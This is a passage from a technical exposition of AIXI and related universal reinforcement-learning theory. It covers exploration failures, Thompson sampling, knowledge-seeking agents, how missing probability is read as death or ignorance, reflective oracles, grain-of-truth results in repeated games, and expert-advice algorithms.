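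If AIXI started infinitely many detours, its true value at those steps would tend to zero, and so would its estimate of that value. But the true environment is deterministic, so its weight in the mixture never falls below its initial weight w. Taking the first action forever would earn 0.5 in that environment, so AIXI's estimate for that policy is always at least w/2. Because AIXI follows the policy with the highest estimate, its estimate for its own policy cannot tend to zero. AIXI must therefore stop taking detours after some step t₀.

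A second environment is identical up to step t₀, but from then on the second action always gives a reward of 1. AIXI never discovers this and receives 0.5 per step forever, half of what is available. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. Unlike a dogmatic prior, it does not depend on an unfortunate choice of machine.

Other agents share part of this difficulty. In a rich enough class of environments, an agent must keep exploring forever, because actions that have brought no reward so far might bring some later. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, if that requires its value to converge to the optimal value with probability one.

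### Thompson sampling and recoverable environments

Thompson sampling adds exploration by drawing one environment at random from the agent's hypothesis class, with probability equal to the environment's current weight. The agent follows the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the discount weight has passed, then draws again. If the version of the two-lever machine in which the right lever always gives a reward of 1 has a weight of 0.05, the agent needs 20 draws on average to select it. The agent then pulls the right lever and learns what reward it gives.

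*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that in every environment in the class, the expected difference between the highest achievable value and the value of the agent's policy tends to zero, whatever positive weights the agent started with. The theorem needs no special assumption about discounting, but it allows that the agent can keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less frequent.

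The reason it works is easiest to see when the environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment that overstates the available reward, it receives less than predicted and discards that environment. If it draws one that understates the reward, it may not be able to rule that environment out while following the policy that is optimal for it. But the agent also draws the true environment from time to time, and the rewards it then receives can rule out the one that understated them.

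This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the first of 1,001 levers always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that plans as AIXI does, with equal weights on the 1,000 possibilities and a discount factor of 0.9, stays with the first lever and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps. A Thompson sampler that draws again at every step tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 units.

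The exploration can also do permanent harm. In Hutter's pair of environments, a Thompson sampler with equal weights has a 50% chance of earning nothing forever, yet it still counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about BayesExp, Lattimore's agent, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough. It can be optimal in the long run by entering a trap, and it takes actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful.

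To turn asymptotic optimality into a guarantee about total reward, we also need to assume that the environment is recoverable, meaning that early mistakes matter less and less. More exactly, suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the start. The difference between their expected values from step t onward must tend to zero as t grows.

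In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average loss of reward per step tends to zero. This holds if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the number of steps that carry nearly all the remaining weight grows more slowly than the current time step t. Thompson sampling therefore eventually receives almost as much reward per step as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

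Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose a mistake takes 50 steps without reward to undo. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, those steps carry 99.5% of the remaining weight, however late the mistake occurs. If the weight of step t is instead e^(−√t)/√t, the agent becomes more patient over time, and the 50 steps carry 2.5% of the remaining weight after a million steps and 0.25% after a hundred million.

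Recoverability does not guarantee that AIXI is asymptotically optimal. The machine with two levers is recoverable, since a pull has no effect on later payouts, but AIXI may still never try the better lever. Increasing patience helps in some restricted classes. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the probability at which the right lever becomes worth trying from 1/11 to 1/101. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent whose patience grows without limit is asymptotically optimal in the class of environments that have finitely many observable states and in which the agent keeps returning to every state, whatever it does. Orseau's result rules out such a guarantee for the class of all computable environments.

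In a computable environment, AIXI can therefore predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may still act badly. Compressibility would not guarantee good actions either, since both environments in Hutter's pair are about as compressible as an environment can be.

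## AIXI in environments with no regularity

A computable law can produce percepts that are pure noise. Four environments built from fair coin tosses show how much reward an agent can still earn. The benchmark is Hutter's AIμ, an agent that knows the environment's law and follows the best policy for it. All values below assume a discount factor of 0.9.

### Four environments made of coin tosses

In the noise environment, each percept consists of a random picture and a reward of 0 or 1. A coin toss sets the reward, whatever the agent does. Every policy has a value of 1/2, so AIXI's policy has the same value as AIμ's. Small differences between the hypotheses in AIXI's mixture determine its action. If two actions tie exactly, the definition of AIXI allows either, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out.

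In the guessing game, the agent names a bit, a coin lands, and the agent earns 1 if the two match. Actions now affect the reward, but the toss is independent of everything the agent has seen. Each guess is therefore right with probability one half, even if the agent has a halting oracle. Over 1,000 guesses, every policy has an expected reward of 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. AIXI can learn the rule of the game, but this does not increase its expected reward.

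In the copying game, the agent sees a random bit and receives a reward of 1 if its next action repeats that bit. The bits are almost certainly incompressible, so AIXI's mixture has a log loss of about one bit per step on them forever. But a policy that repeats each bit receives the full reward. The rewards are the regular part of the data, like the copies in the earlier sequences of repeated bits.

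Suppose the law of the copying game takes 50 bits to describe, and a rival law, under which the rewards are also coin tosses, takes 20. The true law predicts every reward with certainty, while the rival gives each one a probability of one half. After 30 steps the two laws have equal weight, and after 40 the true law has about 1,000 times the weight of its rival. An agent that always follows the simplest hypothesis not yet contradicted may never switch to the true law, because the rival gives every possible record a positive probability and so is never contradicted. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, notes this weakness in noisy environments.

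The last environment has two buttons. At each step a hidden coin decides which button ends all reward forever, while the other pays 1. Every policy survives ten steps with probability 2^(−10), or 1/1024, and has a value of

0.1 × (1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.81 × 1/8 + …) = 1/11.

AIXI is optimal here, but it almost certainly ends up with nothing. The environment also counts as recoverable in the sense defined earlier, because the best and worst policies have the same value.

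| Environment | Are the percepts compressible? | Best value | Value of AIXI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guessing game | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copying game | no | 1 | depends on the prior |
| Two buttons | yes | 1/11 | 1/11 |

The two-button environment produces a few rewards of 1 and then zeros forever. This sequence is about as compressible as a sequence can be, yet the environment's best achievable value, 1/11, is the lowest. If a light showed the result of each hidden toss before the agent pressed a button, the percepts would become incompressible and the best achievable value would rise to 1. The reward an agent can get therefore depends on regularity in how actions lead to reward, not on whether its percepts are compressible.

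The agent must also be able to discover this regularity safely. If it considers the light equally likely to mark the safe button or the fatal one, it has a 50% chance of losing all reward on its first press. It therefore estimates the best achievable value as 1/2, although AIμ would get 1.

### How often does noise look like a pattern?

An agent surrounded by noise might come to believe in patterns that are not there, but for M the probability of this is bounded. Let λ be the law of the fair coin, so that λ(x) = 2^(−n) for a string x of n bits. If x is the sequence of coin tosses seen so far, the probability that M(x) is ever at least 2^k times λ(x) is at most 2^(−k).

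To prove this, collect the strings at which the ratio M(x)/λ(x) first reaches 2^k. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most one. Each string x in the collection satisfies

λ(x) ≤ 2^(−k) M(x).

Adding these inequalities shows that the coin produces some string in the collection with probability at most 2^(−k). The proof uses only the defining inequality of a semimeasure, so the bound holds for M with or without normalisation.

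The probability that M's total log loss is ever at least 10 bits lower than that of a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 is at most 1/1024. For 20 bits, it is below one in a million. This bound covers all sequence lengths at once, whereas the earlier counting argument gave a similar limit for strings of one fixed length.

The bound holds even though long random records contain many striking coincidences. A million fair coin tosses include a run of at least 20 equal tosses about 61% of the time. But a program that predicts the run must specify where it starts, which takes about 20 bits for most positions. Those bits cancel what the program saves on the run itself.

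The same proof works for AIXI if we replace λ with the true environment μ, M with the mixture ξ, and strings with histories under AIXI's policy. The posterior weight of μ is its prior weight multiplied by μ/ξ, so with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k), it never falls below 2^(−k) times its initial value. μ is therefore very unlikely to lose nearly all its weight by chance. The bound doesn't ensure that μ ever gets most of the weight, since other hypotheses may predict the same percepts for the actions AIXI takes.

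An agent can still lose some reward by seeing false patterns. Suppose it considers only the next reward and may either guess a coin toss or take a reward it knows to be 0.6. It guesses only when it gives one side a probability above 0.6, so its forecast is off by more than 0.1 whenever it guesses. If the environment takes 40 bits to describe, the convergence theorem limits the expected number of such guesses to about 1,390, ignoring constants. Each guess loses 0.1 on average, so the expected total loss is at most about 139, even over an infinite run.

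None of this prevents the agent from holding false beliefs about actions it never takes. In the noise environment, AIXI could believe forever that a button it never presses would end all its reward. This belief doesn't reduce its reward there, but a similar belief can greatly reduce it in the copying game.

### When the prior spoils the copying game

In the copying game, the policy "always answer 0" is right half the time, so it earns an average reward of 1/2. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on this policy by giving high weight to environments where any departure from it brings zero reward forever.

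The bound on the weight of the true environment implies that the prior can do this forever with high probability. Suppose the ordinary mixture ξ, from which the dogmatic prior is constructed, gives the copying game a weight of 2^(−50). If AIXI always answers 0, the weight stays above 2^(−60) with probability at least 99.9%. The policy of always answering 0 has a value of at least 0.45 in the copying game after any history, so its value under ξ then never falls below 0.45 × 2^(−60). If the dogmatic prior's threshold ε is 2^(−62), AIXI therefore answers 0 forever with probability at least 99.9%.

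Other policies do worse. For example, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI answer wrongly except at every fiftieth step, which gives an average reward of 0.02 per step. The uniform prior also fails here, because an agent using it never learns that copying is rewarded.

An agent that considers only its next reward escapes the dogmatic prior, as in Leike and Hutter's prediction task, because it learns that wrong answers earn nothing. AIXI looks further ahead, so it also considers the punishment that the dogmatic prior predicts for later steps.

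Leike and Hutter say that, without further assumptions about the universal machine, we cannot tell whether AIXI succeeds at every sequence prediction task, or even in every bandit problem (a choice between levers with fixed reward distributions). Other agents have a guarantee that covers the copying game. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a policy whose value approaches the optimum with probability one in every computable environment, provided the agent's horizon is bounded, as it is with a constant discount factor. A wrong copy has no lasting effect, so this agent's value in the copying game approaches 1.

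### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

AIXI may never try the action that would correct a false belief. One response is to make learning the agent's goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that aims to explore its world completely instead of maximising reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) presents the idea as a principled way to make agents explore when rewards are rare.

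The difficulty lies in defining knowledge. An entropy-seeking agent values a percept e at −log₂ ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability its mixture gave to that percept. It therefore seeks surprises. In expectation, this reward is the entropy of its forecast. An information-seeking agent values the reduction in uncertainty about which environment is the true one, measured as the entropy of its weights before the percept minus their entropy afterwards. *AIXIjs* derives the expected value of this reduction as

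Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ),

where w(ν) is the current weight of hypothesis ν, and KL(ν ‖ ξ) is the relative entropy between its forecast and that of the mixture.

Suppose a television shows one of 256 pictures at random every second, and a closed drawer contains either a red ball or a blue one, which the agent considers equally likely. The entropy-seeking agent can get 8 bits per second from the television forever, but only one bit, once, from opening the drawer, so it never has a reason to leave the television. The information-seeking agent opens the drawer, because all its hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the pictures, so watching the television can't change the hypotheses' weights.

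The two goals differ by a term that measures noise:

entropy of the forecast = average entropy under each hypothesis + expected information gain.

For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to a fair coin and a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten. It predicts a 1 with probability 0.7, so its forecast has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The two coins have an average entropy of 0.735 bits, and the other 0.147 bits is the information the agent expects to gain from the toss about which coin it has. As the agent learns which coin it has, the expected information gain falls to zero, but the entropy of its forecast approaches 1 bit for the fair coin or 0.469 bits for the biased one.

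If every hypothesis is deterministic, the noise term is zero and the two goals coincide. *AIXIjs* cites proofs by Orseau that the entropy-seeking agent achieves its goal in the long run in deterministic environments. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television screen forever. A variant that values each percept at −ξ(e) has the same weakness, because its expected value per step is −1/256 with the television and −1/2 with the drawer. In a gridworld experiment in *AIXIjs*, both kinds of surprise-seeking agent stayed to watch a source of noise, while the information-seeking agent explored.

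The information-seeking agent may watch noise for a while if it is unsure whether the noise hides a pattern. But if it starts with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information in total, however long it watches. With infinitely many hypotheses, the initial entropy may be infinite, so the agent's definition needs a finite horizon, discounting or a prior with finite entropy.

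*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and proves that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI need not do. The agent could therefore learn the rule of the copying game, but it would have no reason to use the rule to earn reward. Even this agent cannot eliminate every false hypothesis. *AIXIjs* gives the example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can rule out.

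Information gain is also hard to compute. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), practical methods have to maintain a probability distribution over possible environments, which takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to visual tasks such as Atari games.

Missing probability, which arises when a hypothesis may stop producing percepts, can also mislead an entropy-seeking agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two equally weighted hypotheses. Under both, action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and this percept is 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. The agent's expected rewards are

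for α: −0.1 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.432,

for β: −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5.

The agent therefore chooses β, although only α can reveal which hypothesis is true. If we normalise the forecasts, α provides one bit of information and β provides none, so the agent chooses α. Whether we should normalise depends on how we interpret the missing probability.

### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy needs a history that ends with a percept to choose the next action, so if no percept arrives, the agent can never act again.

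They prove that each policy keeps the same value if we replace this silence with a state that the agent cannot leave and in which every reward is 0. This is because AIXI's value already counts missing probability as zero reward. Death therefore has a value of zero by definition, without anyone having to assign it separately.

This makes the agent's choices depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.3 at every step forever and another leads to certain death. The agent compares 0.3 with 0 and stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, it compares −0.7 with 0 and chooses death. With ordinary probability measures, subtracting a constant from all rewards would not change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could make a dangerously capable agent shut itself down, but admit that a suicidal agent would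 be a risk in itself.

An agent cannot learn from its own death. Suppose the fatal button in the two-button environment stops the percepts instead of producing zeros, and compare this with a safe environment that gives a reward of 1 whichever button the agent presses. Each time AIXI survives, the odds in favour of the safe environment double, because survival is certain there and has a probability of one half in the real one. After AIXI survives ten steps, the odds have risen by a factor of 1,024, yet the next press is still fatal with probability one half. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, since survival is evidence of safety, but AIXI can never observe the evidence against safety.

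Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along its own path, even in a risky environment. I think this limit is less striking than the ten-step example, because an agent can survive forever with positive probability only if the true risks it faces also shrink to zero.

AIXI may still believe that actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

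### Missing probability as ignorance

A hypothesis may also cease to produce predictions without implying that the world will end. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They say they know of no strong argument that this missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

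On this reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set. If rewards cannot be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. Each policy then has the same value as under the death reading, so AIXI makes the same choices.

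The two readings differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a one-half probability of stopping without producing a percept. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights add up to one. The values of always taking each action are as follows.

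| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Under the death reading, action 2 earns 2 only while the agent survives, so the agent prefers action 1. Under the ignorance reading, the worst outcome is a reward of 1 at every step, so action 2 is never worse than action 1 and the agent prefers it. Normalisation removes the missing probability, so action 2 earns 2 every time.

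The ignorance reading also avoids the odd effect of subtracting a constant from all rewards. If subtracting 1 makes rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives −1 at every step. An agent that could earn 0.3 per step before the subtraction now compares −0.7 with −1, so it still avoids the action with missing probability. When rewards are non-negative and include 0, as in AIXI's usual definition, the choice of reading makes no difference.

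Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified form of normalisation. Normalisation would not solve AIXI's problem in the copying game, because the dogmatic prior's punishing environment gives explicit rewards of 0, and that threat remains even if no probability is missing.

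## AIXI in environments that work against it

A coin-toss environment treats every agent alike, but an environment can also single out one agent. Suppose AIXI faces two buttons. After any history, the environment works out which button AIXI would press, pays 0 for that button and 1 for the other, and shows nothing except the reward. (We fix a rule for breaking ties, so AIXI always has exactly one choice.)

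AIXI gets no reward at any step. An agent that chooses each press by tossing a fair coin gets an average reward of one half per step, because exactly one button gives a reward at each step and the agent presses it half the time.

### What AIXI comes to expect

AIXI's percepts in this environment are an endless sequence of zeros, which is maximally compressible, and AIXI predicts them well. Suppose the law "every reward is 0, whatever the agent does" takes 20 bits to describe. The law is false, because the other button always gives a nonzero reward, but its predictions are correct for every action AIXI takes. By dominance, AIXI's mixture ξ assigns the zeros so far a probability of at least 2^(−20), so its total log loss never exceeds 20 bits. Whenever ξ assigns a probability above 0.1 to a nonzero reward on AIXI's next press, the zero that follows adds more than 0.152 bits of loss, so this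 can happen at most 131 times.

AIXI's experience is the same as it would be in an environment that gave zero reward whatever the agent did. That environment is computable, and in any computable environment AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value, which here is zero. Because AIXI follows the policy with the highest estimated value, its estimates for all other policies also tend to zero. AIXI becomes almost certain that tossing a coin would earn nothing, although it would actually earn one half.

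AIXI could believe that the environment contains a reward, unlocked by one of an enormous number of secret codes, as long as no single policy has a noticeable chance of entering the right one.

*On the Computability of AIXI* and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* use a similar environment to prove that no program can compute AIXI. The environment gives a reward of 0 at each step while the agent follows AIXI's policy, and 1 at every step from the first deviation on. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that chooses its actions by coin toss has a value of 10/11, while AIXI has a value of 0.

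### Why this environment is outside AIXI's class

Suppose the two-button environment belonged to AIXI's class, with prior weight w. It is deterministic and would predict every zero correctly, so its weight could never fall below w. In this environment, always pressing the button that AIXI would not press earns 1 at every step, so AIXI's estimate for that policy would always be at least w. This contradicts the result that all of AIXI's estimates tend to zero, so the environment is outside the class.

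AIXI is therefore uncomputable, because a program that computed its choices could also run this environment. An agent that only has to come within a fixed margin of the best estimated value is easier to compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a halting oracle is enough to run such an agent, so the oracle is also enough to run the environment that defeats that agent.

If the agent is computable, the environment built against it is computable too. As in Legg's result for predictors, the environment's program consists of the agent's program and a short, fixed instruction. An agent with a 10,000-bit program therefore gets no reward in some environment whose program is slightly longer, although a simple agent that chooses its actions by coin toss does well there.

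AIXI's class contains this computable environment, but AIXI's guarantee there is very weak. The environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight, about 2^(−10,000). Some policy earns 1 in the environment at every step, so AIXI's highest value estimate never falls below that prior weight. AIXI's estimate for its own policy converges to the true value, so the true value cannot tend to zero. As far as this argument shows, though, it could stay as low as about 2^(−10,000). Thompson sampling does much better, because its expected value approaches the optimum of 1.

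### Matching pennies and the grain of truth

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player earns 1 if the sides match, and the second earns 1 if they differ. The two-button environment amounts to this game, with AIXI as the first player and an opponent who always knows which side AIXI will show.

Suppose both players are AIXIs. Each player's environment then contains an uncomputable opponent, so we cannot assume that the player's hypothesis class includes that environment. Neither player is therefore guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

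In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that the behaviour of Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain about which members of the class they face.

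The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a small class that works. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses these rewards for each player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/4 |

The class contains one strategy for each time t, including t = infinity. Each strategy cooperates until time t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

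If tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the best response can be to cooperate again after a defection, which no strategy in the original class does. Suppose both players are defecting, and one suspects that the other is playing tit-for-tat. Returning to cooperation lowers that player's payoff by 1/4 in the next round, but raises it by 1/2 in every later round if the suspicion is right.

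Meulemans and colleagues explain why we cannot repair the class just by adding whatever is missing. If the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's hypotheses, we can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs, and so perhaps its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's hypotheses. The class of all computable strategies has the same problem, because the best response to a mixture of all of them need not be computable. John Nachbar proved impossibility results for classes with particular combinations of properties, as did Dean Foster and Peyton Young.

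### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 on input x with probability above p?" The program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The rules are:

- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
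- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

The last case arises when the probability is exactly p, or when T may run forever without an output.

Random answers avoid the contradiction in Putnam's argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle's rules allow either answer.

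An agent can use the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose it compares two actions with values V(α) and V(β). It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, either answer leads to a best action. A program with the oracle can therefore follow an optimal policy for any environment that such programs can run.

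The class of all environments that programs with a given reflective oracle can run solves the grain-of-truth problem. The oracle assigns any missing probability to actual outputs. A Bayesian mixture over the class belongs to the class, as do environments that contain other Bayesian agents with the same kind of mixture.

In matching pennies, two agents that know each other's strategies must both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. If the first were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better to show tails as well.

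The same reasoning applies to an environment that queries the oracle for which button an agent is more likely to press and rewards the agent for pressing the other. An agent that knows how this environment works presses each button with probability one half and receives an average reward of one half. A Bayesian agent that has to learn how it works has no such guarantee.

Reflective oracles need not be as powerful as halting oracles. Leike's thesis describes a search that approaches a reflective oracle in the limit. At stage k, a program assigns rough answer probabilities to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps, and checks whether the answers break the rules. If they do, it backtracks and tries other answers. Because each stage has finitely many options and a reflective oracle exists, the answers eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have.

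A halting oracle can therefore calculate how agents that use this reflective oracle will behave. An environment with a halting oracle could still deny all reward to any such agent that does not randomise.

### What the agents learn about one another

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns players who know the game. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain-of-truth problem in 2016, but concentrated on unknown games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide a solution and show that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium to within any margin ε. The players come to act as if they were randomising where the equilibrium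 requires it, although the definition of a Bayesian player does not require this.

A grain of truth is not enough to ensure good play if the players must also learn the game. In an example from Leike's thesis, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but a dogmatic prior can make it expect that any change would end all reward forever. A similar prior can keep the first player to its own pattern, and both can continue this way forever while correctly predicting their own rewards. A player who knew that the game was matching pennies could rule out such a permanent loss.

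Thompson sampling solves this problem too. If all the agents use it over the reflective class, then for any ε, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to one. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents do not know its rules.

The agents may still have false beliefs about situations that never arise, so their strategies need not be good responses there. They may also have made irreversible mistakes while exploring. The theory assumes that all the agents share one reflective oracle. When several sets of mutual expectations would be consistent, the oracle selects one, which solves a coordination problem that separately designed agents would have to solve another way.

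### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues study embedded agents whose hypotheses, unlike AIXI's, describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma and believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability q. Its expected rewards are

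for cooperating: 3/4 × q,

for defecting: 1/4 × q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3/4 × q.

Cooperating is better if q is above 2/3. When the agent plays an exact copy of itself, q is 1, so it cooperates and earns 3/4. If both copies defected, each would earn 1/4.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. It recommends defecting even against a copy, because defecting earns 1/4 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that is part of its world should treat its own choice as evidence. Someone who accepts causal decision theory can accept all their theorems about prediction and still reject this way of choosing actions.

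A universal prior gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, because they have shorter descriptions. Two unrelated agents with 10,000-bit programs take about 20,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one agent take little more than 10,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always have some mutual information.

These agents also need a grain of truth, since their hypotheses must cover universes that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. They prove that it exists and present it as an alternative to reflective oracles. They also prove convergence to something weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent comes close to a best response according to its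 own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about the effects of actions it does not take.

### Exponential weights

All the guarantees so far require the true environment to belong to some class, or at least to agree with a member of the class on the agent's path. The theory of prediction with expert advice drops this requirement. In every round, each of N experts recommends an action to the learner. An opponent then assigns each action a loss between 0 and 1, by any rule, even an uncomputable one. The opponent may know the learner's algorithm and all its past actions, but not its current random draw.

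The exponential-weights algorithm generalizes the earlier method for guessing bits. It starts by giving every expert equal weight. In each round, it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and takes the action that expert recommends. It then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where loss is the loss of the action that expert recommended and η is a small positive number.

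To see why this works, we can follow the total weight. By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies the total weight by at most

e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8),

where the expectation is over the learner's random draw. After T rounds, the total weight is still at least the weight of the best expert, which started with a share of 1/N. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

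learner's expected loss ≤ best expert's loss + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η is the square root of 8(ln N)/T. The regret is then at most

√((T/2) ln N).

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. The regret is at most about 186, or 1.9% of the rounds. For 100 million rounds, with η adjusted, the regret is at most about 18,600, or 0.02% of the rounds.

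The algorithm does well on the two buttons. Suppose one expert always recommends the left button and the other always recommends the right. One button gives a reward of 1 in each round, so over 10,000 rounds at least one of these experts would have earned 5,000 or more. With two experts the regret bound is 59, so the algorithm's expected total reward is at least 4,941, while AIXI receives no reward.

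The guarantee is relative to the best expert on the list, so it is weak if that expert does badly. It also requires the learner to find out what reward the other actions would have given. With the two buttons, the learner can infer this because exactly one of them gives a reward. In general, a learner that sees only its own rewards needs a different algorithm and more time. Exp4, a standard algorithm for this case, has an expected total reward at most about 526 below the best expert's for two actions, 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds.

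### When actions change the future

Regret in this sense compares the learner's losses with those an expert would have had against the same moves by the opponent. But the opponent might have moved differently if the learner had followed that expert from the start.

Suppose the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat for 10,000 rounds, and its two experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect". In any given round, defecting earns 1/4 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. The weights therefore shift towards defection, and after 1,000 rounds the odds in its favour are about 360 to 1. From then on, the learner earns little more than 1/4 per round.

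The regret bound still holds. A player who always defects earns about 2,501, and tit-for-tat responds with one cooperation followed by defections. Always cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3/4, so defecting was the right choice by this measure. But if the player had cooperated from the start, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 7,500.

Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced the term policy regret in 2012 for the comparison that takes the opponent's reactions into account. Policy regret here is about 5,000, or half a point per round. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, but that learners can achieve it if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds. An opponent with unlimited memory can make the learner's first choice irreversible, so one wrong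 action can forfeit all later reward.

Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter addressed reactive opponents in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (2005). Their algorithm lets a chosen expert act for a block of rounds, and the blocks grow longer over time. In a block of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, an expert that cooperates earns at least 74.25, even if tit-for-tat starts by punishing an earlier defection, while one that defects earns at most 25.75. The algorithm can therefore learn that cooperation earns more over a block, although defection looks better in any single round.

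Poland and Hutter's algorithm learns only from the rewards of the actions it takes, and it can handle infinitely many experts. With every program included as an expert, it becomes a universal learner whose average loss is, in the long run, almost as low as that of any computable strategy. This guarantee holds in any environment, computable or not, but it is limited. It compares the learner's loss with the loss the strategy would have had if it had taken control at the start of each block, after the history the learner had already produced.

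A learner can match the best available strategy and still earn much less than it could have. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the learner's first defection and then defects forever. A learner that explores will eventually try defecting. After that, cooperating earns 0 in every block and defecting earns 1/4 per round, so the learner matches the best available strategy by defecting. It could have earned 3/4 per round if it had never explored.

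### Worst cases over sets of laws

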